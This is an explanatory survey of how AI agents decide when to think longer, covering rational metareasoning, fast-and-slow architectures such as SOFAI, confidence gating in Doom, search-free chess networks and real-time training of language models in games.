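An agent should think for longer when the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the extra time. But it has to estimate that improvement before it does the thinking. In practice, designers rely on signals that are easier to compute, such as low confidence or a nearby enemy.

### What thinking is worth

Researchers call this principle rational metareasoning, because the agent reasons about how much to reason. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set it out for AI in 1991. In the version given in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the agent picks the computation c with the highest value of

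max_a E[u(x) | a, c] − cost(c)

where E[u(x) | a, c] is how good the agent expects the outcome x of action a to be, given what c has revealed. The first term is therefore the expected value of the best action once the thinking is done. The value of a computation is how much better the agent expects to do with it than by acting at once, after subtracting the cost.

Suppose an agent's fast component selects move A, which is worth 0.5. Move B has a 30% chance of being worth 0.9 and is otherwise worth 0, so its average value is 0.27. An agent that acts at once plays A. If it first runs a search that reveals B's true value, it can play B when B is worth 0.9 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The search improves the decision by 0.12. If it takes two seconds and each second of delay reduces the result by 0.04, the agent loses 0.08 and should search. If each second reduces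 the result by 0.10, the agent loses 0.20 and should play A without searching.

A less reliable search is much less useful. If it classifies B correctly only 80% of the time, it will rate B as good in 38% of cases, and B will be worthless in over a third of those. B's average value when rated good is therefore 0.57, only slightly more than A's. The improvement from searching shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.03, which is too small to justify even the lower penalty for searching.

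Uncertainty is a reason to think only if the search could change the agent's move. If B were worth either 0.4 or 0, the agent could be just as unsure about B, but it would play A whatever the search found.

The best amount of thinking also depends on how long the action takes. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2014 calculation by Vul and colleagues, who found that a person making many decisions should usually run very few mental simulations before each one. A single simulation is best when the action takes at most three times as long to carry out as to simulate, but the best number rises with the stakes.

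To see why, suppose each simulation takes a second and picks the better move 70% of the time. A majority vote of three simulations is right 78% of the time. If the action takes two seconds, someone who runs one simulation makes 14 good decisions a minute, and someone who runs three makes about nine. If the action takes 20 seconds, running three simulations is slightly better, with 2.05 good decisions a minute compared with 2.00.

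By this standard, people sometimes think too much. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence than would maximize their earnings.

### How many systems should an agent have?

Calculating the value of every possible computation is usually intractable, and doing so takes time itself. An agent can instead choose among a few ready-made systems that do different amounts of computation. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why there should be two such systems rather than one or many.

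They argue that having more systems lets an agent match its effort more closely to the problem, but choosing between them takes more time and effort. The best number of systems therefore depends on how much problems vary and how hard it is to tell which system a problem needs.

In a hypothetical example, a correct answer earns 20 points. Easy problems need 1 point's worth of thinking, medium ones 5 and hard ones 9, and the three kinds are equally common.

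| Systems available | Average score before the cost of choosing |
|---|---|
| Slow (9) | 11.0 |
| Fast (1) and slow (9) | 13.7 |
| Fast (1), medium (5) and slow (9) | 15.0 |

An agent does better with two systems than with one if it loses less than 2.7 points by choosing between them. A third system is worth adding only if it increases that loss by less than 1.3 points. If every problem were hard, the fast and medium systems would be useless, and the agent would do best with the slow one alone.

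*When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), an earlier version of the work, tested the idea on single choices between two options and on planning several uncertain steps ahead. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. In the 2021 paper, the best fast system does no deliberation under a plausible range of conditions.

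Milli and colleagues add that an agent could learn by trial and error which system suits which situation, without reasoning about the choice. Extra systems would still be a drawback, because learning takes longer with more options and the agent makes poor choices in the meantime. They also suggest that some inconsistency in human judgment may be a sensible use of limited resources rather than irrationality.

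The result explains why having two systems could be efficient, but it is not evidence that people have two. It also doesn't support the stronger claim that intuition and deliberation are different kinds of process, because the systems in the model differ only in how much computation they do.

### Varying the mixture in Tileworld

In *A Question of Balance*, Lloyd-Kelly, Gobet and Lane (2015) tested different mixtures of fast and slow decisions in a simulation called Tileworld. Gobet is one of the psychologists behind template theory and the chess experiments on the Einstellung effect. In Tileworld, two to eight agents move around a 35 × 35 grid and earn rewards by pushing tiles into holes. Tiles and holes appear at random and vanish after a while, and each agent sees only 25 squares at a time. Calculating the best policy in advance is not feasible, since an ordinary computer can't do it even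 for one agent and no tiles once the grid reaches 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 squares.

The fast component recognises patterns and stores rules such as "if there is a tile three squares north and a hole one square east, move north to the tile". When the agent fills a hole, the rules it has just used gain credit, and the most recent ones gain the most. The agent tends to choose rules with more credit, but sometimes tries others. If it has no rule for what it sees, it turns to a problem-solving component, which works out an action from its current goal.

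A stored rule can also trigger problem solving instead of a particular move. The agent can then recognise from experience that a situation needs deliberation, which is one way to avoid De Neys's switching problem.

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues compared agents that used only problem solving, agents that relied on pattern recognition as much as possible, and agents that mixed the two equally. Pattern recognition improved performance by as much as 36.5%, and adjusting that component so that agents used it more improved performance by up to another 3.6%. These are the largest gains across many settings, so a typical gain would be smaller. The gain came from adding a fast component to a slow one, whereas designers usually add a slow component to improve a fast one. Their companion paper, *The Art of Balance* (2015), found that mixing the two components helped most in highly complex environments.

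### A rule for Pac-Man

An agent that deliberates only when it doesn't recognise the state of the game will keep making any mistake it has learned. Other designs use a separate gate to decide when to deliberate. In *Interleaving Fast and Slow Decision Making*, Gulati, Soni and Rao (2020) call theirs "System 0". It looks at the state of the game and quickly decides which component should choose the move, but never proposes one itself.

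The test used a version of Pac-Man with 65 pieces of food and two ghosts, which moved towards the player 80% of the time and at random otherwise. The fast component was a reinforcement-learning player trained for only 50 rounds. The slow one was a Monte Carlo tree search that looked only two moves ahead, because searching deeper was too slow to be useful. Each version of the agent played 2,000 games.

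| Player | Games won | Average time per game |
|---|---|---|
| Fast player alone | 10% | 0.10 s |
| Search alone | 36% | 2.71 s |
| Fast player when a ghost is near, search otherwise | 18% | 2.07 s |
| Search when a ghost is near, fast player otherwise | 44% | 1.89 s |
| As above, but also search early in the game | 42% | 1.76 s |

Switching at random did not help. Using search when a ghost was near won more games than search alone and took 30% less time. With 2,000 games each, the difference between 44% and 36% is too large to be luck, but the one between 44% and 42% could be. The opposite rule, which imitates a fight-or-flight reaction, did much worse, spending time on safe moves and rushing dangerous ones.

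The distance to the nearest ghost is an easily computed proxy for the value of computation. A mistake near a ghost can end the game, so finding a better move matters more there. Distance works less well if the threshold is too large. With a radius of five squares, a ghost was almost always within range, so the agent searched on nearly every move.

Gulati and colleagues assumed that search makes better decisions than the fast player. If that were true in every position, no mixture of the two could beat search alone, but theirs did. A likely explanation is that a two-move search is good at avoiding nearby ghosts but doesn't reach distant food, which the trained player has learned to head for. If so, the mixture won because each component was better in some situations, not only because it saved time.

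Neither component was strong, however, and the programmers already knew that ghosts were the main danger. The times are also measured per game, so a player that dies early looks faster than it is.

### SOFAI: weighing the cost each time

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) doesn't need a rule about ghosts. Its gate is a metacognitive module, a program that monitors the other components and keeps a record of how well they have done. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes how it chooses:

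1. The fast solver proposes an answer and reports its confidence.
2. The module checks the answer against a quality threshold, taking into account the confidence and the fast solver's record. It accepts the answer if it is good enough, or if there is no time to run the slow solver.
3. If the answer fails the check and the task demands a fully correct one, the module calls the slow solver.
4. If the task tolerates imperfect answers, the module estimates how much the slow solver would improve the result and calls it only if the improvement exceeds the cost.

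In one test, SOFAI had to find its way across a grid to an unknown goal. It lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint (such as entering a forbidden square), and earned 10 for reaching the goal. To decide whether to use slow thinking, the module divided the slow solver's average time per move by the time remaining and compared this ratio with the expected gain. If the slow solver needs 20 milliseconds, the ratio is 0.1 when 200 milliseconds remain and 0.5 when only 40 remain. An expected gain of 0.3, on the same scale, would justify slow thinking in the first case but not in the second.

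The module also uses past attempts to adjust this cost. After every 25 paths, it replans some of the recent ones with the slow solver alone, starting from the first move the fast solver chose. If the new paths are better, it calls the slow solver more often in future.

In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the fast solver by making some of its moves random. Their results are averages over 500 paths on each of ten grids. The slow solver alone scored −208 and took 236 milliseconds.

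| Random moves by the fast solver | Fast solver alone | SOFAI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,245 in 0.3 ms | −213 in 207 ms |
| 50% | −721 in 1.6 ms | −146 in 110 ms |
| 25% | −453 in 1.3 ms | −122 in 70 ms |
| None | −622 in 26 ms | −156 in 100 ms |

SOFAI was always quicker than the slow solver, and it scored better than either solver alone unless the fast solver was completely random. In that case, it relied mostly on the slow solver and scored about as well. When the designers made the module more risk-averse, it used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and the average number of broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94.

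In the results reported in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, with no random moves, the fast solver was about four times as quick as SOFAI, and the slow solver's paths were shorter (11.5 moves against 16.3). These results contradict the paper's claim that SOFAI beat both solvers on every measure.

Some of the improvement comes from the fast solver having better examples to learn from than it would alone, rather than from good switching. The fast solver chooses the move that has led to the best results so far, and within SOFAI those include results from the slow solver's moves. The network in expert iteration benefits in much the same way. SOFAI came to use the fast solver for most moves after about 150 paths.

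SOFAI was also applied to 600 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The fast solver was a language model called Plansformer, and the slow solver was a traditional planning program, either Fast Downward or LPG. Here the module could check a proposed plan by simulating it, so it didn't need to rely on a solver's confidence.

| Planner | Correct plans | Shortest plans | Average time |
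|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 71% | 68% | 2.2 s |
| Fast Downward alone | 76% | 76% | 17.1 s |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 84% | 81% | 8.7 s |
| LPG alone | 100% | 46% | 0.7 s |
| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76% | 2.4 s |

Combining Plansformer, the fast solver, with Fast Downward, the slow planner, was a clear success. The combination solved more puzzles than either did alone and took half as long as Fast Downward. But LPG alone solved every puzzle and was three times as fast as Plansformer. Adding Plansformer to LPG produced shorter plans but increased the solving time, which a fast solver is meant to reduce.

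### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

In most games an agent can't check a move before playing it, so the gate has to rely on something like confidence. *System Switch* (Bailo, October 2026) tested how well this works in Doom. The study is small and by one independent researcher, but it separates three properties that are easy to confuse.

Accuracy is how often the agent is right, and calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The gate needs a third property, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. This means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a gate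 set at 97% would catch every mistake.

The fast components were small models that answered multiple-choice questions in a single pass and gave each option a probability. They chose commands such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or going to the exit. Bailo tested them on 600 of these choices from recorded games, and a rule-based program supplied the correct answers. The slow component was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that reasoned before answering and was right 69% of the time.

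In the table, sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much the two models together gained when the slow model answered the 30% of questions on which the fast model was least confident, rather than a random 30%.

| Fast model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sensitivity | Gain in accuracy |
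|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | +0.15 |

The least accurate of these four models made the best partner. The pair reached an accuracy of 0.75, close to the 0.76 it would have reached if the gate had picked out exactly the fast model's mistakes. Good calibration did not guarantee high sensitivity either. Another model, Clef-Flash, had a calibration error of only 0.10 but a sensitivity of 0.68.

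The 0.15 gain over choosing questions at random is somewhat inflated, because Bailo used the same questions to pick the best model and the 30% share as to measure the gain. When these choices were made on half of the games and tested on the other half, the gain was 0.13. It fell to 0.08 when the options appeared in random order, since some models favoured whichever option came first. The evidence that the pair beats the slow model alone is much weaker, and with shuffled options the pair did slightly worse.

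Sensitivity can also be crude. The base version of Laya was right in 98% of fights but never when the correct answer was to leave. Its confidence was high in fights and low at exits, but among questions of the same kind, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong. The gate still worked because confidence was low in the kinds of situation the model handled badly.

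Nearly all the fast models also had a bias towards collecting items. When they were wrong, they chose an item 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as they would have by picking a wrong option at random. Qwen had the same bias when it answered without reasoning. Items made up 97% of its wrong choices, compared with 73% when it reasoned. Without reasoning, the gain from consulting Qwen fell from 0.15 to 0.07, because it tended to repeat the fast models' mistakes.

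### Why the gain disappeared in live play

Bailo then had the agents play 33 three-minute games that kept running while the slow model reasoned, and no version reached the exit. The gate opened when the fast model was unsure three times in a row, or when the agent seemed stuck, for example because it had barely moved or kept repeating a command. SwiftSage uses similar signs of trouble.

The table shows averages over three games for each version, using the typed-decisions version of Laya.

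| Player | Map areas visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| With the slow model, short plans | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| With the slow model, lasting plans | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| With a fixed command to explore | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

In the last version, the gate opened on the same signals, but the agent explored for a while instead of consulting the slow model. It covered just as much ground as it did with the slow model. The base version of Laya, the best partner on recorded questions, never moved in any game when left alone, but either the slow model or the fixed command to explore got it moving. The content of the reasoning therefore added little, and most of the benefit came from interrupting the fast model and sticking to something else.

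The earlier gain did not carry over partly because live play limited the time for thinking. The slow model could take as long as it needed on the recorded questions, but in live play the agent chose a command every half second, or about 360 times a game. Passing 30% of those choices to a model that takes at least nine seconds would require at least 16 minutes of thinking for three minutes of play. Bailo addressed this by letting each plan guide many choices, but the lasting plans were typically based on an image 9 to 29 seconds old when they began.

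The answers to the recorded questions were also flawed. The program that supplied them never counted exploring as correct, although the agent usually needed to explore in a real game. A pair could therefore score well on the questions without being any better at finding the exit.

The slow model also lacked information about whether doors were locked, because the game's text description reported only that they were closed. Bailo had told the model that some doors need keys, which was true on another map. In 17 of the 25 cases where a closed door stopped a plan, the model concluded that it needed a key, and it tried opening the door only once. Without the hint about keys, it went back to collecting items. The gate had opened at a sensible moment, but the model needed to try the door, not think more, to find out whether it was locked.

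Reasoning may have helped the agent survive. It died about half as often with the slow model's lasting plans as with the fixed command, and the difference was larger with the base version of Laya (0.7 deaths per game compared with 3.7). With only three games for each version, these differences could be due to chance.

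## Are two separate components necessary?

A program can answer quickly in some positions and spend longer on others without a separate component for each. Researchers disagree about what "System 1" and "System 2" refer to in AI, so the literature doesn't settle whether two components are needed.

### Conflicting uses of the labels

Some researchers call a language model's quick pattern recognition System 1 and its written reasoning System 2. *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* (Lee, 2026) reports that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, used the terms roughly this way in July 2026, when he described the change from ordinary language models to reasoning models as a move from System 1 towards System 2.

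In the October survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) defines a System 1 model as one that turns a situation directly into a choice or a score, usually in a single pass through the network. One example is Jev, which never generates text and which its developer sells as a "System One model" (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026). Roitman calls language models in general System 2 machines because they produce their answers one token at a time. A language model that answers without written reasoning is therefore System 1 in Chi's usage but System 2 in Roitman's.

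In *Learning to Play*, Plaat equates System 1 with evaluating a position and System 2 with search. He also lists System 1 as approximate and System 2 as exact, but Monte Carlo tree search, which the book covers at length, only estimates a move's value from samples.

| Usage | System 1 | System 2 | Psychological features kept | Psychological features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi | Language model recognising patterns | Reasoning model | Speed, working in steps | Two different kinds of process |
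| Roitman | Model that decides in one pass | Any language model | Speed, working in steps | Simulating possibilities |
| Plaat | Evaluating a position | Search | Learned recognition, simulating possibilities | Limited working memory |

Evans and Stanovich define the two types of thinking by their use of working memory, and none of these uses of the terms follows that definition. Chi's comes closest, since a reasoning model can store intermediate results in the text it writes. Roitman adopts the terms only as an analogy, and *CogJev* (2026), which tests models like Jev on psychology experiments, treats "System One" as an operational label. Using the terms loosely is reasonable, but two programs described as having a "System 1" and a "System 2" may have little in common.

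### Playing like a person

In *CogniPlay*, Rautureau and Piette (2025) aim for a program that plays more like a person, whereas most designers who use the System 1/System 2 split want a stronger player. Their design is for general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has little time to prepare.

The fast component uses small patterns on the board to sort the legal moves into good and bad. If it finds just one good move, the program plays it at once. Otherwise the slow component, a tree search with limited memory, examines only the good moves. The fast component then learns from the result.

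This program could never discover that a move it had dismissed was the best one. That would be a flaw in a program built to win, but Rautureau and Piette hope that human-like biases will emerge. They also accept that limiting the search's memory slightly weakens play. When they described CogniPlay, it was a work in progress with no results. They planned to compare its moves with those of people and to ask human judges about its style.

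In chess, a program can imitate people well without a slow component. Monroe and colleagues trained a network called Maia-3 to predict the moves of players at a given rating in online blitz, a fast form of chess. It matched 57.1% of their moves without search. Search raised the match rate of an earlier program, which had more than four times as many parameters, only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

However, blitz players have little time to deliberate, so search might help more in predicting slower games. Maia-3 also learned from a large collection of human games, whereas Rautureau and Piette want a method that works when few records of human play exist.

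### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a chess program could play without search during the game. They took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 0.05 seconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which they used to train a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates.

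To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't try out the opponent's replies. Memorisation can't explain its strength, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions used to test it had appeared in training.

The table shows ratings from a tournament among the programs and the share of 10,000 puzzles that each one solved.

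| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, no search | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network, no search | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network, no search | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela's value network, no search | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

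The network solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but it was weaker over whole games. It also remained about 400 rating points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it had learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish's search could do. Adding search to Leela still raised its best search-free rating by 440 points.

The network is better known for its grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in blitz games on the chess site Lichess. Against other programs on the site, it was rated only 2,299. Both ratings are valid, because Elo ratings depend on the pool of opponents. But people have little time to calculate in blitz, so the higher rating shows that the network can beat strong players under time pressure.

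The program also depends on search more than it appears to. Labelling the training positions took the equivalent of about 24 years of Stockfish running continuously. As in expert iteration, the slow search happened during training. The experiment shows that a program can play well without searching during a game, but not that it could have learned to play so well without search.

Later networks continued this line of work. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that chooses a move in a single pass. The paper calls BT4 grandmaster-level, although in the paper's own test against a person, BT4 won 5–0 against one player rated above 2,100.

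Such networks might improve if they were trained specifically to play without search. Leela's policy learns from games played with search. Without search, it reaches different positions, for which its training has prepared it less well. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) therefore proposes that the network play against itself without search and learn from whether it wins, draws or loses.

### Looking ahead within a single pass

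A network that plays without search may still look ahead in its internal calculations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move.

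To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly so that Leela chose a different move, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the square of the player's second move cut the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the most influential unrelated square cut the odds enough to lower a 50% probability to 37%.

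They found two other signs of look-ahead. One part of the network often passes information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. A simple decoder could also identify that second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. The researchers chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that it happens in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly from one position to another.

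In *System 1.5*, Oh and Gobet compare Ruoss and colleagues' network to the rapid pattern recognition of human experts, and also argue that intuition and analysis lie on a continuum. Leela fits the idea of a continuum better than the comparison with pattern recognition, because its quick answer can include some calculation.

That calculation doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had found the correct move but the final output was different. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the last layers usually replaced with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counteract this bias towards safety,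 it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. A search only one move deep, comparing the positions after both moves, could therefore have corrected most of these mistakes. This is a good reason to keep a separate search even when the network can look ahead by itself. A search can also run for longer in a difficult position, whereas the network always has 15 layers.

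### Training one model under time pressure

In real-time games, designers usually add a second component so the agent can keep acting while it plans. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026) tests whether a single model can learn to manage its own time instead. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to play Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing lanes of traffic.

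Each game had three training tasks and one task that the model saw only in testing. The test-only Frogger task was to cross the road and come back, and the test-only Snake task was to eat numbered pieces of food in order. As in the AgileThinker experiments, the researchers measured time in tokens. In the tests, the game advanced every 50 to 400 tokens.

They changed the usual training in three ways:

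- **Real-time practice.** The game keeps running while the model reasons, so the model can learn when thinking for longer costs too much.
- **Updates during reasoning.** The model receives each new state of the game as it appears, not only after it has acted. If a car moves into its path, it can change its plan halfway through.
- **Gradually increasing speed.** The game starts slowly and speeds up over the course of training.

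The number of tokens between updates at training step n is

Δₙ = 1600 × (Δ_end/1600)^(⌊n/40⌋/16)

where Δ_end is the final setting and ⌊n/40⌋ is the number of complete blocks of 40 steps so far. If the final setting is 50, the interval shrinks by about 20% after each block. It starts at 1,600 tokens, is down to 283 halfway through training, and reaches 50 at step 640.

The researchers added these changes one at a time in Snake. The table shows the average reward (maximum 1) at 200, 100 and 50 tokens per update.

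| Training | Training tasks: 200 | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| With real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| With updates during reasoning as well | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With gradually increasing speed as well | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

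At the fastest setting, the three changes together raised the reward on the training tasks from 0.02 to 0.85. Real-time practice accounted for most of the gain. Updates during reasoning helped mainly at the slowest setting, where the model had time to use them. Gradually increasing the speed raised the reward a lot on the training tasks but by only 0.03 on the new task at the fastest setting, so some of what the model learned about playing quickly didn't transfer. Because the researchers always added the changes in the same order, the table doesn't show how much each would help alone.

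The agents' failures in the new Frogger task suggest what the model had learned. At 50 tokens per update, the model trained on a game that waits for each move always failed because it acted too slowly. Another version, which had to choose an action before every update, was never late but made a fatal decision in 76% of games and won the other 24%. The fully trained model, which could let an update pass and keep thinking, won 69% of games, was too slow in 19%, and made a fatal decision in 12%.

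The researchers also trained a reactive agent that chose actions without written reasoning. On the training tasks, the full method beat this agent by an average of 33 percentage points. Even at the fastest settings, reasoning did at least as well as reacting. The experiment is evidence that an agent doesn't need a separate slow component, but it doesn't show that slow thinking is unnecessary.

### Was the comparison with AgileThinker fair?

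The single model also did far better than AgileThinker, which runs a planner and a reactive thread side by side. Averaged over all speeds, the single model earned 83% of the maximum reward on the new tasks, while AgileThinker earned 18%. The researchers attribute the gap partly to AgileThinker's fixed division of time between thinking and acting, which their model doesn't have.

But this version of AgileThinker used a model that had trained only on games that wait for each move. In Snake, real-time practice alone raised that model's reward from 0.02 to 0.55 at the fastest setting. AgileThinker had no such practice, so its low score may be due more to its training than to its design.

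The games were also much faster than those for which Wen and colleagues designed AgileThinker. They gave it at least 4,000 tokens per step, and its reactive thread worked best with 2,000 or more. Here it had at most 400 tokens between updates. Their version also used much larger models, which may be better at using an unfinished plan.

A fair test would train both of AgileThinker's threads in real time and give the two designs the same total computation, but the paper reports no such experiment. It does show that a small model with suitable training can beat a two-part agent without such training, which matters when deciding whether to work on training or add a second component.

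The fairest comparison in the paper is with the version that had to act before every update, because it started from the same model and also trained under time limits. Its lower scores support letting the model decide how long to think, although it also lacked the gradual increase in speed. All these results come from one small model in two simple games, and the training method requires control over the game's speed.

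### A teacher that works between games

A slow component can also help without taking part in the game. *The World Won't Wait* (October 2026) tests this with RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Agents read a text description of the game. The game keeps running while they decide, and their previous action stays in effect until they choose another. Scores measure progress towards a target, with a maximum of 100.

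The reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six types of game when the games paused for each decision, but it averaged only 1.5 to Jev's 13.5 when they kept running. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per decision, and Jev took half a second. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, though. Ten models of Jev's kind each averaged less than a second per answer, and the best of them scored only 16.6.

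The researchers' training method, TORSI, uses GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher and Jev as its student. Each round has four steps:

1. Jev plays a set of practice tasks in real time.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures, returns to saved points in those games, and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed down.
3. GPT-6.1-sol drafts instructions, Jev tries them at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
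4. Jev keeps the new instructions only if they raise its score on a separate set of tasks.

One instruction for Mario, for example, is to release the jump button before trying to jump again. Jev's network itself doesn't change.

Jev's average on the final test tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2 over two rounds, with gains in all six types of game. Practice was essential to this improvement. The table shows Jev's average after one round with different parts of the method.

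| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 13.5 |
| Teacher studies failures only | 13.1 |
| Teacher also tries other actions | 14.1 |
| Student also tries the draft instructions | 13.1 |
| Both kinds of practice | 19.4 |

Studying the failures did not help until GPT-6.1-sol could test its ideas and see whether Jev could carry them out in time. But the versions with more practice also used more computation, and the researchers did not correct for this.

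The instructions also worked for some other players. They raised the average score of StartLux 4B, another fast model, from 12.2 to 25.1. Most of that gain came from one obstacle-avoidance game, where its score rose from 2 to 65. In the other five types of game, its average rose only from 14.3 to 17.2. With the same instructions, a larger StartLux model improved in four types of game and got worse in two.

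Jev can't write its own instructions because it doesn't generate text, so this method needs a second model. But a fast player doesn't always need a teacher. Qwen3-4B learned to manage its time in Frogger and Snake without one, although its scores there can't be compared with Jev's because the tasks and the way of measuring time were different. TORSI did best among the methods the researchers tested for improving Jev's instructions, but they did not compare it with training a single model in real time.
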